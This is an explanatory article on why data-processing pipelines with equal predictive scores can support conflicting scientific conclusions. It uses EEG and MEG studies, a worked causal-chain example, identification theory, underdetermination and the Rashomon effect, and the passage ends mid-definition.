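# When data-processing pipelines tie on a performance metric but disagree about the scientific quantity

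## What does it mean for pipelines to tie on a score and disagree about the science?

Scientists seldom draw conclusions from raw measurements. They first put a brain recording or a gene-sequencing run through steps that clean it, discard parts of it and summarise the rest, and the statistical model receives only the result. A pipeline is the full chain of steps from the raw measurements to the data, model or labels on which a conclusion rests. Most steps allow several reasonable choices, so the same measurements can go through many different pipelines. One common way to choose is to train a predictive model on each pipeline's output and keep the pipeline whose model predicts best.

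However, studies often use prediction to learn about something else. A psychiatrist who trains a classifier on brain recordings may want to know which brain regions work differently in depression. That is the target, the scientific quantity of interest (statisticians call it an "estimand" when it is exactly specified). The classifier's accuracy is a proxy metric, a performance score that researchers use to judge the pipeline in place of the target. Two pipelines can have the same score and imply different answers about the target.

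### From electrodes to a score

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Fang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A brain functional network framework based on EEG connectivity*, used EEG to distinguish 24 people with major depressive disorder from 29 healthy controls. The raw data for each person were five minutes of voltages from 128 electrodes, recorded while the person's eyes were closed.

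They filtered the signal to keep frequencies between 0.5 and 48 Hz, which removes slow drift and mains hum. They then split the recording into separate components and removed those that a labelling tool rated at least 80% likely to come from the eyes or muscles. A voltage is a difference between two points, so an EEG also needs a reference. They used an electrode at the crown of the head, while other studies re-reference, for instance by subtracting the average of all electrodes.

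Fang and colleagues then computed two connectivity measures for every pair of 64 electrodes in five frequency bands. A connectivity measure quantifies how closely the signals at two electrodes move together. The phase-locking value is high when the timing gap between two rhythms stays constant. The Pearson correlation, of which they used the absolute value, is high when two voltages rise and fall together. They kept the strongest 24% of connections and used a support vector machine, a standard classifier, to label participants who were not in its training data.

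Accuracy is the share of cases that a classifier labels correctly. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen control. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the outcome is a number instead of a label, the usual score is the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual values.

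The classifier using individual connections reached an AUC of 0.85 with phase locking and 0.82 with Pearson correlation. The order reversed on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracies in the two groups, with 75% for phase locking and 76% for Pearson correlation. With 53 participants, neither difference means much, so the two pipelines tie. Pipelines tie when their scores are equal or differ by too little to detect or to matter. Reversals between metrics can also be large. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) examines a model that predicts applicants' first-year grades. The model predicted race better than it predicted those grades when measured by AUC, but worse when measured by mean squared error.

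The two connectivity measures gave broadly similar maps of altered connections in depression. They gave different results when Fang and colleagues looked for hubs, the electrodes that many of the network's shortest paths run through. With phase locking, the depressed group had stronger hubs in the central region in three frequency bands, and weaker frontal and parietal hubs in the alpha band (8–13 Hz). With Pearson correlation, the differences were concentrated in the parietal region. But central alpha hubs were stronger under Pearson correlation too, by a similar amount, so part of the difference between the measures probably lies in which results cleared a significance threshold.

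A clearer example comes from magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. In *Replication and validation of two novel magnetoencephalography functional connectivity measures*, Scheijbeler, Molleson and colleagues (2026) compared 57 people with Alzheimer's disease and 56 controls. In the theta band (4–8 Hz), one connectivity measure, phase lag time, was higher in patients. Another, joint permutation entropy, was lower, even though they had inverted it so that higher values also mean stronger connectivity. The AUCs were 0.78 and 0.73 respectively, which they describe as similar. A logistic regression learns from the labelled data whether high values go with patients or with controls, so the AUC doesn't show the direction of the effect.

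Scheijbeler and colleagues consider the variation between measures consistent with the idea that the brain communicates in several modes at once, on different timescales. If that is right, both findings are true but describe different quantities, and they seem to conflict only because the word "connectivity" is used loosely for both. But a researcher who had used only phase lag time, and reported that theta connectivity rises in Alzheimer's disease, could not have told from the AUC that a comparable measure gives the opposite result.

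### Admissible pipelines, and a notation

Disagreement matters only among admissible pipelines, meaning those a researcher can defend for the stated question on grounds fixed before seeing the result. *Electrical Brain Activity and Its Functional Connectivity*, a study of modern jazz dancers, computed two connectivity measures that can both qualify. Ordinary coherence, a common measure, may overestimate connectivity because the signal from a single source in the brain spreads to many electrodes, which can make unconnected sites look connected. Imaginary coherence avoids this by ignoring all simultaneous activity, but it may underestimate connectivity because some of that activity reflects real connections.

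A pipeline can score well and still be unsuitable for the scientific question. Kessler, Enge and Skeide (2025), in *How EEG preprocessing shapes decoding performance*, ran 2,592 pipelines on each of seven EEG experiments and found that removing eye and muscle signals generally lowered accuracy. In one experiment, participants searched for a target on the left or right of a screen. Their eyes tended to drift towards it, so a classifier could use eye movements to tell which side it was on. The uncleaned pipeline is therefore a poor choice for studying the brain's own signals, even though it scores better.

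Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the use of AI in science, give a compact notation. Let $x$ be the raw measurements and $\phi$ a pipeline, which turns $x$ into processed data $P_\phi(x)$. A model $F_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$ predicts an outcome $y$ from those data, and a loss $L$ measures how bad each prediction is. The best attainable loss under the pipeline is

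$$R(\phi) = \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[L(F_\theta(P_\phi(x)),\, y)\big],$$

the average loss that remains after the best possible choice of $\theta$. Let $C(\phi)$ be the scientific conclusion that the same pipeline yields: a connectivity pattern, say, or a list of causes. The troublesome case is

$$R(\phi_1) \approx R(\phi_2) \quad\text{but}\quad C(\phi_1) \neq C(\phi_2).$$

Zhan and colleagues also index both quantities by setting, such as the clinic or the instrument, which matters when data come from more than one place. $R(\phi)$ is an average over a whole population, and a real study can only estimate it from the people it recruited.

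### A worked example

Three variables are enough to produce the troublesome case exactly. Suppose $Y$ is the severity of a symptom, $X_1$ is a brain process that contributes to it, and $X_2$ is something that the symptom brings about, such as drowsiness that shows up in the recording. All the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped) and independent:

$$X_1 \sim N(0,1), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,1), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,2),$$

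where the second number in each bracket is a variance. One pipeline outputs $X_1$ and the other outputs $X_2$. Nobody has told the analysts which variable comes before the symptom and which after.

The variance of $Y$ is $1+1=2$, and that of $X_2$ is $2+2=4$. The covariance of $Y$ with $X_1$ is 1, so the best prediction from $X_1$ is $X_1$ itself, with a mean squared error of 1. The covariance of $Y$ with $X_2$ is 2, so the best prediction from $X_2$ is $(2/4)X_2 = X_2/2$, with a mean squared error of $2 - 2^2/4 = 1$. Each pipeline therefore accounts for half the variance of $Y$, or $R^2 = 0.5$.

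The pipelines would also tie on any other score that depends only on predictions and outcomes. The predictions $X_1$ and $X_2/2$ both have variance 1 and covariance 1 with $Y$, and everything is Gaussian, so the pair (prediction, outcome) has the same distribution under either pipeline. For example, if a clinician splits $Y$ at zero into "high" and "low", both pipelines have an accuracy of 3/4 and an AUC of 5/6. A different cut-off would change these values, but they would still be the same for both pipelines.

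| | $X_1$ alone | $X_2$ alone | Both variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best prediction of $Y$ | $X_1$ | $X_2/2$ | $(2X_1 + X_2)/3$ |
| Mean squared error | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| $R^2$ | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Accuracy, $Y$ split at 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| AUC, $Y$ split at 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| True change in $Y$ per unit added to the input | 1 | 0 | 1 for $X_1$, 0 for $X_2$ |

The pipelines disagree in the last row. Raising $X_1$ by one unit raises $Y$ by one unit, but setting $X_2$ to any value has no effect on $Y$, just as keeping a patient awake would not cure a symptom that makes people drowsy. An analyst who calls the predictor "the driver" of the symptom is right under the $X_1$ pipeline and wrong under the $X_2$ pipeline. If the analyst also reads the fitted slope as an effect size, the $X_2$ pipeline gives an effect of 0.5 when the true effect is zero. In statistical terms, the score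 does not identify the effect, because more than one effect size is compatible with the same score.

*Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) credits this example to Wright in 1921 and gives the general formulas behind the table's slopes. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) made it well known in machine learning in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, with noise variances of $\sigma^2$, $\sigma^2$ and 1. The scores tie only when $\sigma^2 = 1/2$, which gives the same proportions as above, but the mismatch between score and target does not depend on a tie. In one of their training settings, $\sigma^2 = 10$, so $X_2$ accounts for about 95% of the variance of $Y$ and $X_1$ for only half. An analyst who went by the score would choose the consequence over the cause.

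### Predicting and explaining

Giving the model both variables improves the score, but the best prediction then puts a weight of 1/3 on $X_2$, which has no effect on $Y$. $X_2$ gets this weight because it is a consequence of $Y$ and contains information about $Y$ that the cause lacks. That information improves prediction but is misleading when the goal is to explain $Y$.

Shmueli's *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010) is the classic statement of this difference in statistics. In her terms, explanatory modelling tests causal hypotheses, so the fitted function should match the causal one as closely as possible. Predictive modelling aims to predict new observations accurately, and the fitted function is only a tool for doing so. She traces the difference to measurement, because theories are about constructs such as anger or poverty, which measured variables represent imperfectly. She also shows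 that a wrong model can sometimes predict better than the correct one, because a deliberately simplified model may vary less from sample to sample. By contrast, the gap in the $X_1$/$X_2$ example remains even with unlimited data.

Shmueli considers prediction useful to science and criticises fields that neglect it. Researchers can use predictive tests to compare competing theories and to learn how much of a phenomenon is currently predictable. In the worked example, an $R^2$ of 0.5 would contradict a theory that $X_1$ alone accounts for 90% of the symptom's variance, even if it left the causal question open.

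### Disagreement, error and sampling noise

Two analyses can also give different answers because one contains a mistake or because they happened to sample different people. These problems need different remedies from a disagreement between pipelines.

Sampling noise is the variation that appears when the same pipeline runs on a new sample, and it shrinks as samples grow. With 53 people, the slope has a standard error of about 0.14 in the $X_1$ pipeline and about 0.07 in the $X_2$ pipeline. With 10,000 people, these fall to 0.01 and 0.005. The estimates are then very close to 1 and 0.5, so the analysts disagree as much as before, but with more confidence. In a real example, Scheijbeler and colleagues split their participants into two cohorts, and the opposite theta effects appeared in both, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation.

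An analyst makes an error by doing something they didn't intend or something the question doesn't allow. *Toward a Taxonomy of Trust for Probabilistic Machine Learning* (Broderick, Gelman and colleagues, 2021) lists four places where an analysis can fail: the data may represent the real-world question badly, the mathematical model may not capture the goal, the algorithm may not solve the mathematical problem, and the code may contain bugs. A bug is clearly an error, and so is putting segments from one person's recording in both the training and the test data, which inflates the score. Competent analysts agree on how to fix such mistakes once someone points them out.

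In the modelling step, Broderick and colleagues note, trust can also break down because other reasonable choices would have led to substantively different conclusions. Debugging can't remove this kind of disagreement between pipelines. But a choice that seems reasonable at first can later prove to be a mistake. In their forecast of the 2020 US presidential election for *The Economist*, some early assumptions about how states' results vary together turned out to be flawed, and they noticed some of the problems only after publication, when certain prediction intervals looked implausible.

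The analyst with the $X_2$ pipeline processed the data correctly but has a false belief about the symptom. The prediction rule is unbiased because $X_2/2$ is exactly the average value of $Y$ given $X_2$. The analyst's error was to infer that what predicts the symptom also drives it, and the score could not have revealed that error.

### When a tie is harmless

If the only goal is prediction, either pipeline will do. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (2026) uses the example of a barometer, whose reading helps to forecast the weather but does not cause it. A clinic that screens new patients of the same kind with the same equipment can likewise use $X_2$ as a predictor and check its predictions against later diagnoses. Predictive success is not enough to justify an intervention, because past forecasts do not show what a new treatment would do. Even in screening, pipelines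 with equal scores can classify the same person differently. In the worked example, the two pipelines put one person in three on opposite sides of the zero cut-off.

A tie is also harmless when the pipelines lead to the same conclusion. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) advises automated research systems to check whether a conclusion holds across reasonable pipelines, since a finding that appears under only one arbitrary normalisation method is weaker than one that survives the alternatives. By that standard, Fang and colleagues' best-supported hub result is the weakening of parietal hubs in the alpha band, which they found with both phase locking and Pearson correlation. But agreement is weaker evidence when the pipelines are similar. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that signals spreading from one brain source to many electrodes can distort both measures, so the two could agree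 and still share the same fault.

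## When can a score determine the quantity of interest?

In the example with $X_1$ and $X_2$, the score did not determine the effect, even though the analysts knew the score exactly. Statisticians and economists have a general theory of when this happens. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) reduces it to one definition that covers statistical models, finite populations and causal questions.

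### Worlds, observations and targets

Let $\mathcal{W}$ be a set of possible worlds, one for every state of affairs that the analyst has not ruled out. An observation map $\lambda$ gives, for each world $w$, what the analyst would observe there. A target map $\tau$ gives the value of the quantity of interest in that world. The target is identifiable at an observation $\ell$ if $\tau(w)$ takes the same value in every world where $\lambda(w) = \ell$. Otherwise the analyst can at best report the identified set,

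$$H(\ell) = \{\tau(w) : w \in \mathcal{W},\ \lambda(w) = \ell\},$$

which contains every value of the target that remains consistent with the observation and the assumptions. A target is identifiable when this set has exactly one member.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. If they bought at least one of each, the identified set for the number of oranges is {1, 2, 3, 4}. A total of $3 would have identified the number, since only one orange and one apple cost $3. The $10 total does identify a different target, whether the number of apples is even, because any number of oranges costs an even number of dollars. Whether data are good enough therefore depends on the target, the observation and the assumptions together.

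Assumptions remove worlds from $\mathcal{W}$. Basse and Bojinov illustrate this with missing data. Suppose that 80% of patients report an outcome, with an average of 0.6. The average over all patients is $0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2\,m$, where $m$ is the unknown average of those who did not report. If $m$ could be any number, so could the overall average. If outcomes always lie between 0 and 1, the overall average lies between 0.48 and 0.68. If the analyst also assumes that failure to report is unrelated to the outcome, the only possible value is 0.6. A reported value of 1.3 would refute the assumption about the range, but no reported value could refute the assumption about why data are missing, because the reports would be the same whatever the other patients' outcomes were.

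In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) calls a target partially identified when the set is smaller than the logical range but larger than a single point, as with the interval from 0.48 to 0.68. He calls the trade-off in the example the Law of Decreasing Credibility, meaning that stronger assumptions make an inference less credible.

### The score as the observation

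Now let the observation be a pipeline's score. The score identifies the target at every value it can take if, and only if, no two worlds with equal scores differ in the target. The proof takes two lines:

- If two such worlds exist, the identified set at their common score contains two values.
- If none exist, each possible score goes with one value of the target, so the target is a function of the score.

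One kind of target always passes this test. If the question is how well $Y$ can be predicted from the processed data in this population, the score is the answer. For most other targets, the analyst needs assumptions. Take the $X_1$ pipeline with its $R^2$ of 0.5, and suppose the analysts also know that $X_1$ has variance 1, that $Y$ has variance 2 and that all relationships are linear. If $X_1$ changes $Y$ by $\beta$ per unit and nothing hidden influences both, then $\beta^2 \times 1 = 0.5 \times 2$, so $\beta$ is 1 or $-1$. Other assumptions give other sets:

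| Assumptions | Effects of $X_1$ on $Y$ compatible with $R^2 = 0.5$ |
|---|---|
| A hidden variable may influence both | Any number |
| No hidden variable influences both | $-1$, 0 or 1 |
| The same, and $Y$ does not influence $X_1$ | $-1$ or 1 |
| The same, and the effect is not negative | 1 |

The following example illustrates the top row. Let $U$ be a hidden variable with variance 1, let $X_1 = U$, and let $Y = \beta X_1 + (1-\beta)U + N(0,1)$. The recorded data satisfy $Y = X_1 + N(0,1)$ for every $\beta$, so the score is always the same. But raising $X_1$ by one unit while holding $U$ fixed changes $Y$ by $\beta$, which could be 40 or $-40$.

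The score is the same in all four rows, and only outside knowledge narrows the set. But a score can sometimes identify the effect. Under the assumptions of the second row, if $R^2$ were zero, the effect must be zero too.

### Three places where information is lost

The processed data are computed from the raw data, and the score from the processed data. Two worlds that produce the same raw data therefore also produce the same processed data, and two worlds that produce the same processed data have the same score. The identified sets are nested accordingly:

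$$H_{\text{raw}} \subseteq H_{\text{processed}} \subseteq H_{\text{score}}.$$

Processing and scoring can only enlarge the set or leave it unchanged. If the set is smaller after processing, the reduction comes from an assumption built into the pipeline.

Four versions of the running example show information being lost at each stage. The original chain is $X_1 \to Y \to X_2$, and the negative chain differs only in that $Y = -X_1 + N(0,1)$. In the version with two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, with variances 1 and 4, and $Y = X_1 + X_2/2$. The reversed chain is $X_2 \to Y \to X_1$.

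| World | $R^2$ from $X_1$ | Slope of $Y$ on $X_1$ | Correlation of $X_1$ and $X_2$ | True effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Negative chain | 0.5 | $-1$ | $-0.5$ | $-1$ |
| Two causes | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Reversed chain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

**The score may omit information that is in the processed data.** The negative chain has the same score as the others, but a plot of $Y$ against $X_1$ shows a line that slopes downwards. The two magnetoencephalography measures with opposite effects in Alzheimer's disease were another example. Statistics teachers make the same point with Anscombe's quartet, four data sets that share the same means, variances, correlations and regression lines but look quite different when plotted. Looking at the processed data solves this problem and takes little effort.

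**The pipeline may have merged raw states that differ in the target.** Zhan and colleagues express this with an equivalence relation. Two raw measurements $x$ and $x'$ are equivalent under a pipeline $\phi$ if the pipeline gives the same output for both:

$$x \sim_\phi x' \iff P_\phi(x) = P_\phi(x').$$

If the target differs between $x$ and $x'$, no model that receives only their shared output can recover the difference, however large or well trained it is. For example, a pipeline that takes the absolute value of the Pearson correlation can give 0.6 both for electrodes whose signals rise and fall together and for electrodes whose signals move in opposite directions. Taking the absolute value does no harm if the question concerns only the strength of the connection, but it makes a question about the direction unanswerable.

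The $X_1$ pipeline merges worlds in the same way by dropping $X_2$. The world with two causes and the reversed chain can't be told apart from $X_1$ and $Y$ alone, although the effect of $X_1$ is 1 with two causes and 0 in the reversed chain. An analyst who kept $X_2$ could distinguish them, because $X_1$ and $X_2$ are uncorrelated only in the world with two causes.

The remedy here is to go back to the raw data, but Blocker and Meng (2013), in *The potential and perils of preprocessing*, point out that these often no longer exist. NASA grades satellite data from Level 0 (raw) to Level 3, and processing typically becomes irreversible at Level 2. Blocker and Meng reported that one solar telescope then being planned would be unable to keep its Level 0 or Level 1 data. Microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, are commonly corrected by subtracting the background signal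 and cutting off everything below a fixed threshold. The choice of correction can strongly affect the estimated change in a gene's activity between two conditions, especially when the gene is barely active in one of them.

Their example from astrophysics shows that a pipeline can also create a finding. Several teams estimated the temperature and spectral index (how emission varies with wavelength) of the dust in star-forming clouds. They found a negative correlation between the two estimates, contrary to earlier theory. But both estimates came from the same observations, so their errors were linked, and the teams calculated the correlation from the estimates alone. Researchers who later modelled the measurements and the dust together concluded that the negative correlation was an artefact, even though it had appeared statistically significant with narrow confidence intervals.

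Preprocessing can help, because the people who run an instrument often understand its errors better than anyone who later uses the data. Blocker and Meng show that analysis in stages can sometimes be more efficient and robust than standard estimators applied in a single stage. Preprocessing becomes a problem when the states it merges differ in something a later user will ask about, and whoever designs the pipeline may not know what that will be.

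**The measurements may never have settled the matter.** The original and reversed chains have the same entries in every column of the table except the last. In fact they agree on everything that anyone could compute from the three variables. The reversed chain is

$$X_2 \sim N(0,4), \qquad Y = \tfrac{1}{2}X_2 + N(0,1), \qquad X_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}Y + N(0,\tfrac{1}{2}).$$

The variance of $Y$ is $4/4 + 1 = 2$, and that of $X_1$ is $2/4 + 1/2 = 1$. The covariance of $X_2$ and $Y$ is $4/2 = 2$, that of $Y$ and $X_1$ is $2/2 = 1$, and that of $X_2$ and $X_1$ is $2/2 = 1$. These values match those in the original chain. Means, variances and covariances determine a Gaussian distribution, so the two worlds have the same joint distribution. But the effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ is now 0 instead of 1, and the effect of $X_2$ is 0.5 instead of 0. The analyst who called $X_2$ the driver and reported an effect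 of 0.5 would therefore be right here, despite being wrong in the original chain.

The joint distribution is also unchanged in a third arrangement, where $Y$ influences both $X_1$ and $X_2$ with the same slopes and noise as before. Neither variable then affects $Y$. Causal graphs that imply the same independences are called Markov equivalent. These three all imply that $X_1$ and $X_2$ are correlated but become independent once $Y$ is known. The graph in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ both cause $Y$ is not equivalent to them, because it implies that the two are independent but become correlated once $Y$ is known. So if there is no hidden variable and no independence arises by exact cancellation, the joint distribution leaves three possible pairs of effects of $X_1$ and $X_2$ on $Y$: (1, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0). If the noise weren't Gaussian, the three graphs could produce different distributions.

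D'Agostino McGowan, Gerke and Barrett (2023), in *Causal inference is not just a statistics problem*, built a quartet of data sets to teach this point. Their statistical summaries agree and, unlike with Anscombe's quartet, plotting doesn't tell them apart. Whether an analyst should adjust for a third variable depends on how the data arose. To distinguish such cases, a researcher needs a new kind of observation, such as an experiment that changes $X_1$, or outside knowledge, such as which variable comes first. A better pipeline or model can't help, because it would start from the same measurements.

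### What can go wrong with a single answer

McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, generalises the problem to sciences that never observe the causes of interest directly. The data are proxies $X$, such as sensor readings or questionnaire answers, and the causes are latent variables $S$. For McCormick, a mechanism consists of a distribution for $S$ and a measurement process that turns $S$ into $X$. He starts with a favourable case in which each block of proxies depends on only one latent block and, without noise, reveals it completely. Even then, the proxies determine each latent block only up to an invertible relabelling. If the blocks are unlabelled, the proxies also do not determine which block is which.

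Adding noise does not change this. Suppose a sensor's reading is $X = S + \text{noise}$, where $S$ is the concentration of a hormone. A sensor that responds exponentially to $\tilde S = \log S$ gives $X = e^{\tilde S} + \text{noise}$, which has the same distribution. McCormick's second proposition states this equivalence for any invertible relabelling and any noise that acts separately on each block. Yet if each additional unit of a drug raises the hormone concentration by the same amount, the drug has a linear effect on $S$ and a curved one on $\tilde S$.

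This result is weaker than it may seem. Concentration and log concentration describe the same hormone, and if the drug raises one, it raises the other. The proposition matters when the conclusion depends on the scale, for example when a study reports that two causes add up rather than interact. The reversed chain is more troubling because it changes which variable affects which.

McCormick's third proposition applies to both cases. Suppose that two mechanisms, $M_1$ and $M_2$, produce the same distribution of data, but the correct answer to the scientific question is $a_1$ under $M_1$ and a different answer, $a_2$, under $M_2$. Then any procedure that returns a single answer has an error probability of at least 1/2 under at least one of the mechanisms. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that the procedure returns $a_1$ and $a_2$. These are the same under both mechanisms because the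 data have the same distribution. The procedure can't return both answers, so $p_1 + p_2 \le 1$. The error probabilities are $1-p_1$ under $M_1$ and $1-p_2$ under $M_2$. They add up to at least 1, so the larger is at least 1/2.

With $k$ different answers, the same argument gives a bound of $1 - 1/k$. For the three pairs of effects in the running example, the bound is two thirds. It applies only to single answers, so it would not apply to an analyst who reported all three pairs.

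The bound describes the worst case, so it does not mean that half of all such findings are false. If physiologists have good reason to think drowsiness follows the symptom, the analyst will usually be right to choose the original chain. The bound also counts all errors equally, even reporting an effect of 1.01 as 1.00. For numerical targets, the width of the identified set is more informative.

Averaging many models doesn't help either. McCormick argues that ensembles and calibration (checking that stated probabilities match observed frequencies) don't solve the problem because they deal with uncertainty about predictions. In the running example, the original and reversed chains make identical predictions about new patients, so many perfectly calibrated models could agree on every patient and still leave the effect undetermined. McCormick also distinguishes his problem from the Rashomon effect,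 in which many models predict about equally well, because his ambiguity would remain even if there were only one best model.

### Why a larger sample of the same kind does not help

The economist Tjalling Koopmans introduced the term "identifiability" in 1949 to separate two sources of uncertainty that look alike in practice. One is sampling, because no finite sample can provide the exact probability distribution of the observations. The other would remain even if the analyst knew that distribution, and Koopmans called it a problem of identification.

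In the running example, any set of patients' data is exactly as probable under the original chain as under the reversed one, so the data cannot change the odds between the two, whether there are 53 patients or 53 million. McCormick states as a corollary of his third proposition that the bound of one half holds at every sample size. A larger sample doesn't help in the missing-data example either, because a survey ten times as large has ten times as many missing answers, and the interval remains 0.48 to 0.68. Manski concludes that such problems call for better data rather than more data.

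A larger sample helps when the worlds produce different distributions. For instance, it gives a more precise estimate of the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$, which distinguishes the reversed chain from the world with two causes. Large data collections also often include new sites, instruments or conditions. McCormick accepts that these can shrink the set of compatible mechanisms, but attributes this to the new variation, not the number of records.

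### Underdetermination of theory by evidence

Philosophers call the general problem the underdetermination of theory by evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions. In contrastive underdetermination, the same evidence supports rival theories, as in the running example. The encyclopedia illustrates this with a correlation between violent video games and playground aggression, which could arise because the games cause aggression, because aggressive children seek out the games, or because neglect causes both. In holist underdetermination, a prediction fails, but the evidence doesn't show which assumption behind it is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's theory, postulated another planet and found Neptune. They also postulated a planet to explain Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist, and Newton's theory was at fault.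 Similarly, when an EEG finding fails to replicate, the fault may lie in the hypothesis about the brain or in an assumption of the pipeline.

Underdetermination can be temporary or permanent. McCormick's main historical case was temporary. In the nineteenth century, foul smells, damp and crowding did predict epidemics. This fitted both the theory that bad air causes disease and the germ theory, since sewage carries both smells and microbes. Laboratory cultures and comparisons of water sources later separated the two theories. The standard example of permanent underdetermination is Newton's mechanics, which makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moves at a constant velocity. (*Navigating permanent underdetermination in dark energy and inflationary cosmology* (2025) uses "strong" for exact equivalence of this kind, and "permanent" for rivals whose predictions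 differ but can be arbitrarily close.) The choice between the original and reversed chains is permanently underdetermined for anyone limited to passive recordings of the three variables, but anyone who can change $X_1$ and watch $Y$ can settle it.

Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin object that claims of permanent equivalence are rarely justified, because new instruments and changes in background assumptions can distinguish theories that are equivalent today. They add that two theories with the same predictions can have unequal support, for example because only one follows from a well-confirmed general theory. Both points are sound, and both fit the definition of identifiability. A new instrument changes the observation map, and support from a general theory removes worlds from $\mathcal{W}$. But neither makes the score itself more informative, and a study that has to report its findings now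 can't use future instruments.

Arguing against temporary underdetermination, Philip Kitcher says that the mere possibility of a rival explanation is no reason for doubt. He asks doubters to "give us a rival explanation" so that scientists can judge how serious it is. When pipelines tie, researchers can often supply a rival, since they can write down the reversed chain in one line and run an alternative pipeline. But Kitcher's argument still protects a study from the complaint that some unspecified pipeline might have given a different result.

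Kyle Stanford, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, replies that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives that their evidence supported equally well. His argument rests on historical cases, and other philosophers dispute how far it extends. An analyst computes an identified set over only the worlds he or she has thought of. If Stanford is right, the true world may not be among them, and the set may then contain a single value that is wrong.

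Many scientists would break the tie by choosing the simplest theory. Manski objects that "simplicity" is vague and says he knows of no serious reason to expect simpler hypotheses to be true more often. *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, a recent Cambridge Element, presents a more optimistic view of whether such virtues can resolve actual cases. McCormick says simplicity can be a useful guide but is an assumption like any other, so researchers should declare it. Simplicity doesn't break the tie in the running example, because each of the three equivalent graphs has three variables and two arrows.

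*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) applies the same vocabulary to linear probes, simple classifiers that researchers train on a machine-learning model's internal activations. A probe that distinguishes positive from negative sentiment with 95% accuracy does not single out "the sentiment direction" in the model, because many directions may classify sentiment about as accurately. The paper recommends describing the whole class of solutions and asking what further evidence would narrow it.

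### Construct validity

Psychologists came to the problem through testing. An intelligence test produces a score, but the score alone does not show that the test measures intelligence. Construct validity concerns the assumptions that connect a score with the theoretical quantity it is supposed to reflect. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply the idea to predictive scores. They write the logic as

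$$M \wedge A \rightarrow I,$$

where $M$ is the measured performance, $A$ the additional assumptions and $I$ the intended inference. If the test cases are numerous, independent of the model and drawn at random from one population, the score is a good estimate of how well the model would predict new cases from that population. Any further conclusion needs further assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend stating the inference precisely, listing the assumptions that would make it valid, collecting evidence for and against each, and then narrowing the inference to what the evidence supports.

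In the language of identification, the assumptions $A$ determine which worlds are possible, and an inference is valid if its conclusion is true for every member of the identified set. An inference can therefore be valid even when the quantity isn't identified. For example, under the second row of the earlier table, an $R^2$ of 0.5 doesn't identify the effect of $X_1$, but it rules out an effect greater than 1.

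In the Fragile Families Challenge, many teams tried to predict events in the lives of young people, and all did poorly. Some researchers wondered whether life events are inherently unpredictable, but the scores would also have been low if the sample was too small or if nobody had measured the important predictors. Freiesleben and Zezulka, who use the challenge as a case study, argue that researchers have to rule out these explanations before concluding that life events are inherently unpredictable.

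The most serious objection comes from a rival account of validity. Denny Borsboom and colleagues hold that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and causes the results, so validity belongs to the test and not to an argument about its scores. On this view, establishing $M \wedge A \rightarrow I$ is not enough, because an inference can follow from false assumptions, and the assumptions may be as hard to check as the conclusion. Freiesleben and Zezulka prefer the argument-based account because they are interested in what researchers may infer from a score, and their third step does require evidence. But for some assumptions, such as the absence of hidden causes in the $X_1$ pipeline, the existing data provide none.

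The running example supports the objection up to a point. In the original chain, a larger effect of $X_1$ on $Y$ would raise the score of the $X_1$ pipeline if the noise stayed the same. $X_2$ has no effect on $Y$, and the score of its pipeline depends instead partly on how strongly $Y$ influences $X_2$. So the causal account distinguishes two pipelines that have the same score. But even for the $X_1$ pipeline, a causal link from target to score is not enough to identify the effect. Analysts who know only the $R^2$ and the variance of $X_1$ cannot tell an effect of 1 with a noise variance of 1 from an effect of 2 with a noise variance of 4, because both give an $R^2$ of 0.5.

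## How far apart can nearly equal scores leave the conclusions?

In the running example, even perfect knowledge of the data could not settle the effect of $X_1$. Many targets are easier because the best possible predictor determines them, such as the weight that the best linear model gives to each variable. But researchers never have exactly the best predictor, only one that scores almost as well, and such models can have very different weights.

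*Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) uses the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different models with about the same error, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same incident. Breiman's simplest example is choosing five out of 30 variables for a linear regression. There are 142,506 possible choices, and generally many of them give an error within 1% of the lowest. He wrote out three possible equations with nearly equal error. Only one variable appears in more than one of them, with a coefficient of −0.6 in one equation and −13.2 in another. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data from different random starting weights. He got 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

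Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2019), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into something an analyst can compute. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a class of models, $L(f)$ the expected loss of a model $f$, and $f_{\text{ref}}$ a reference model, ideally the best in the class. The Rashomon set is

$$\mathcal{R}(\varepsilon) = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L(f_{\text{ref}}) + \varepsilon\},$$

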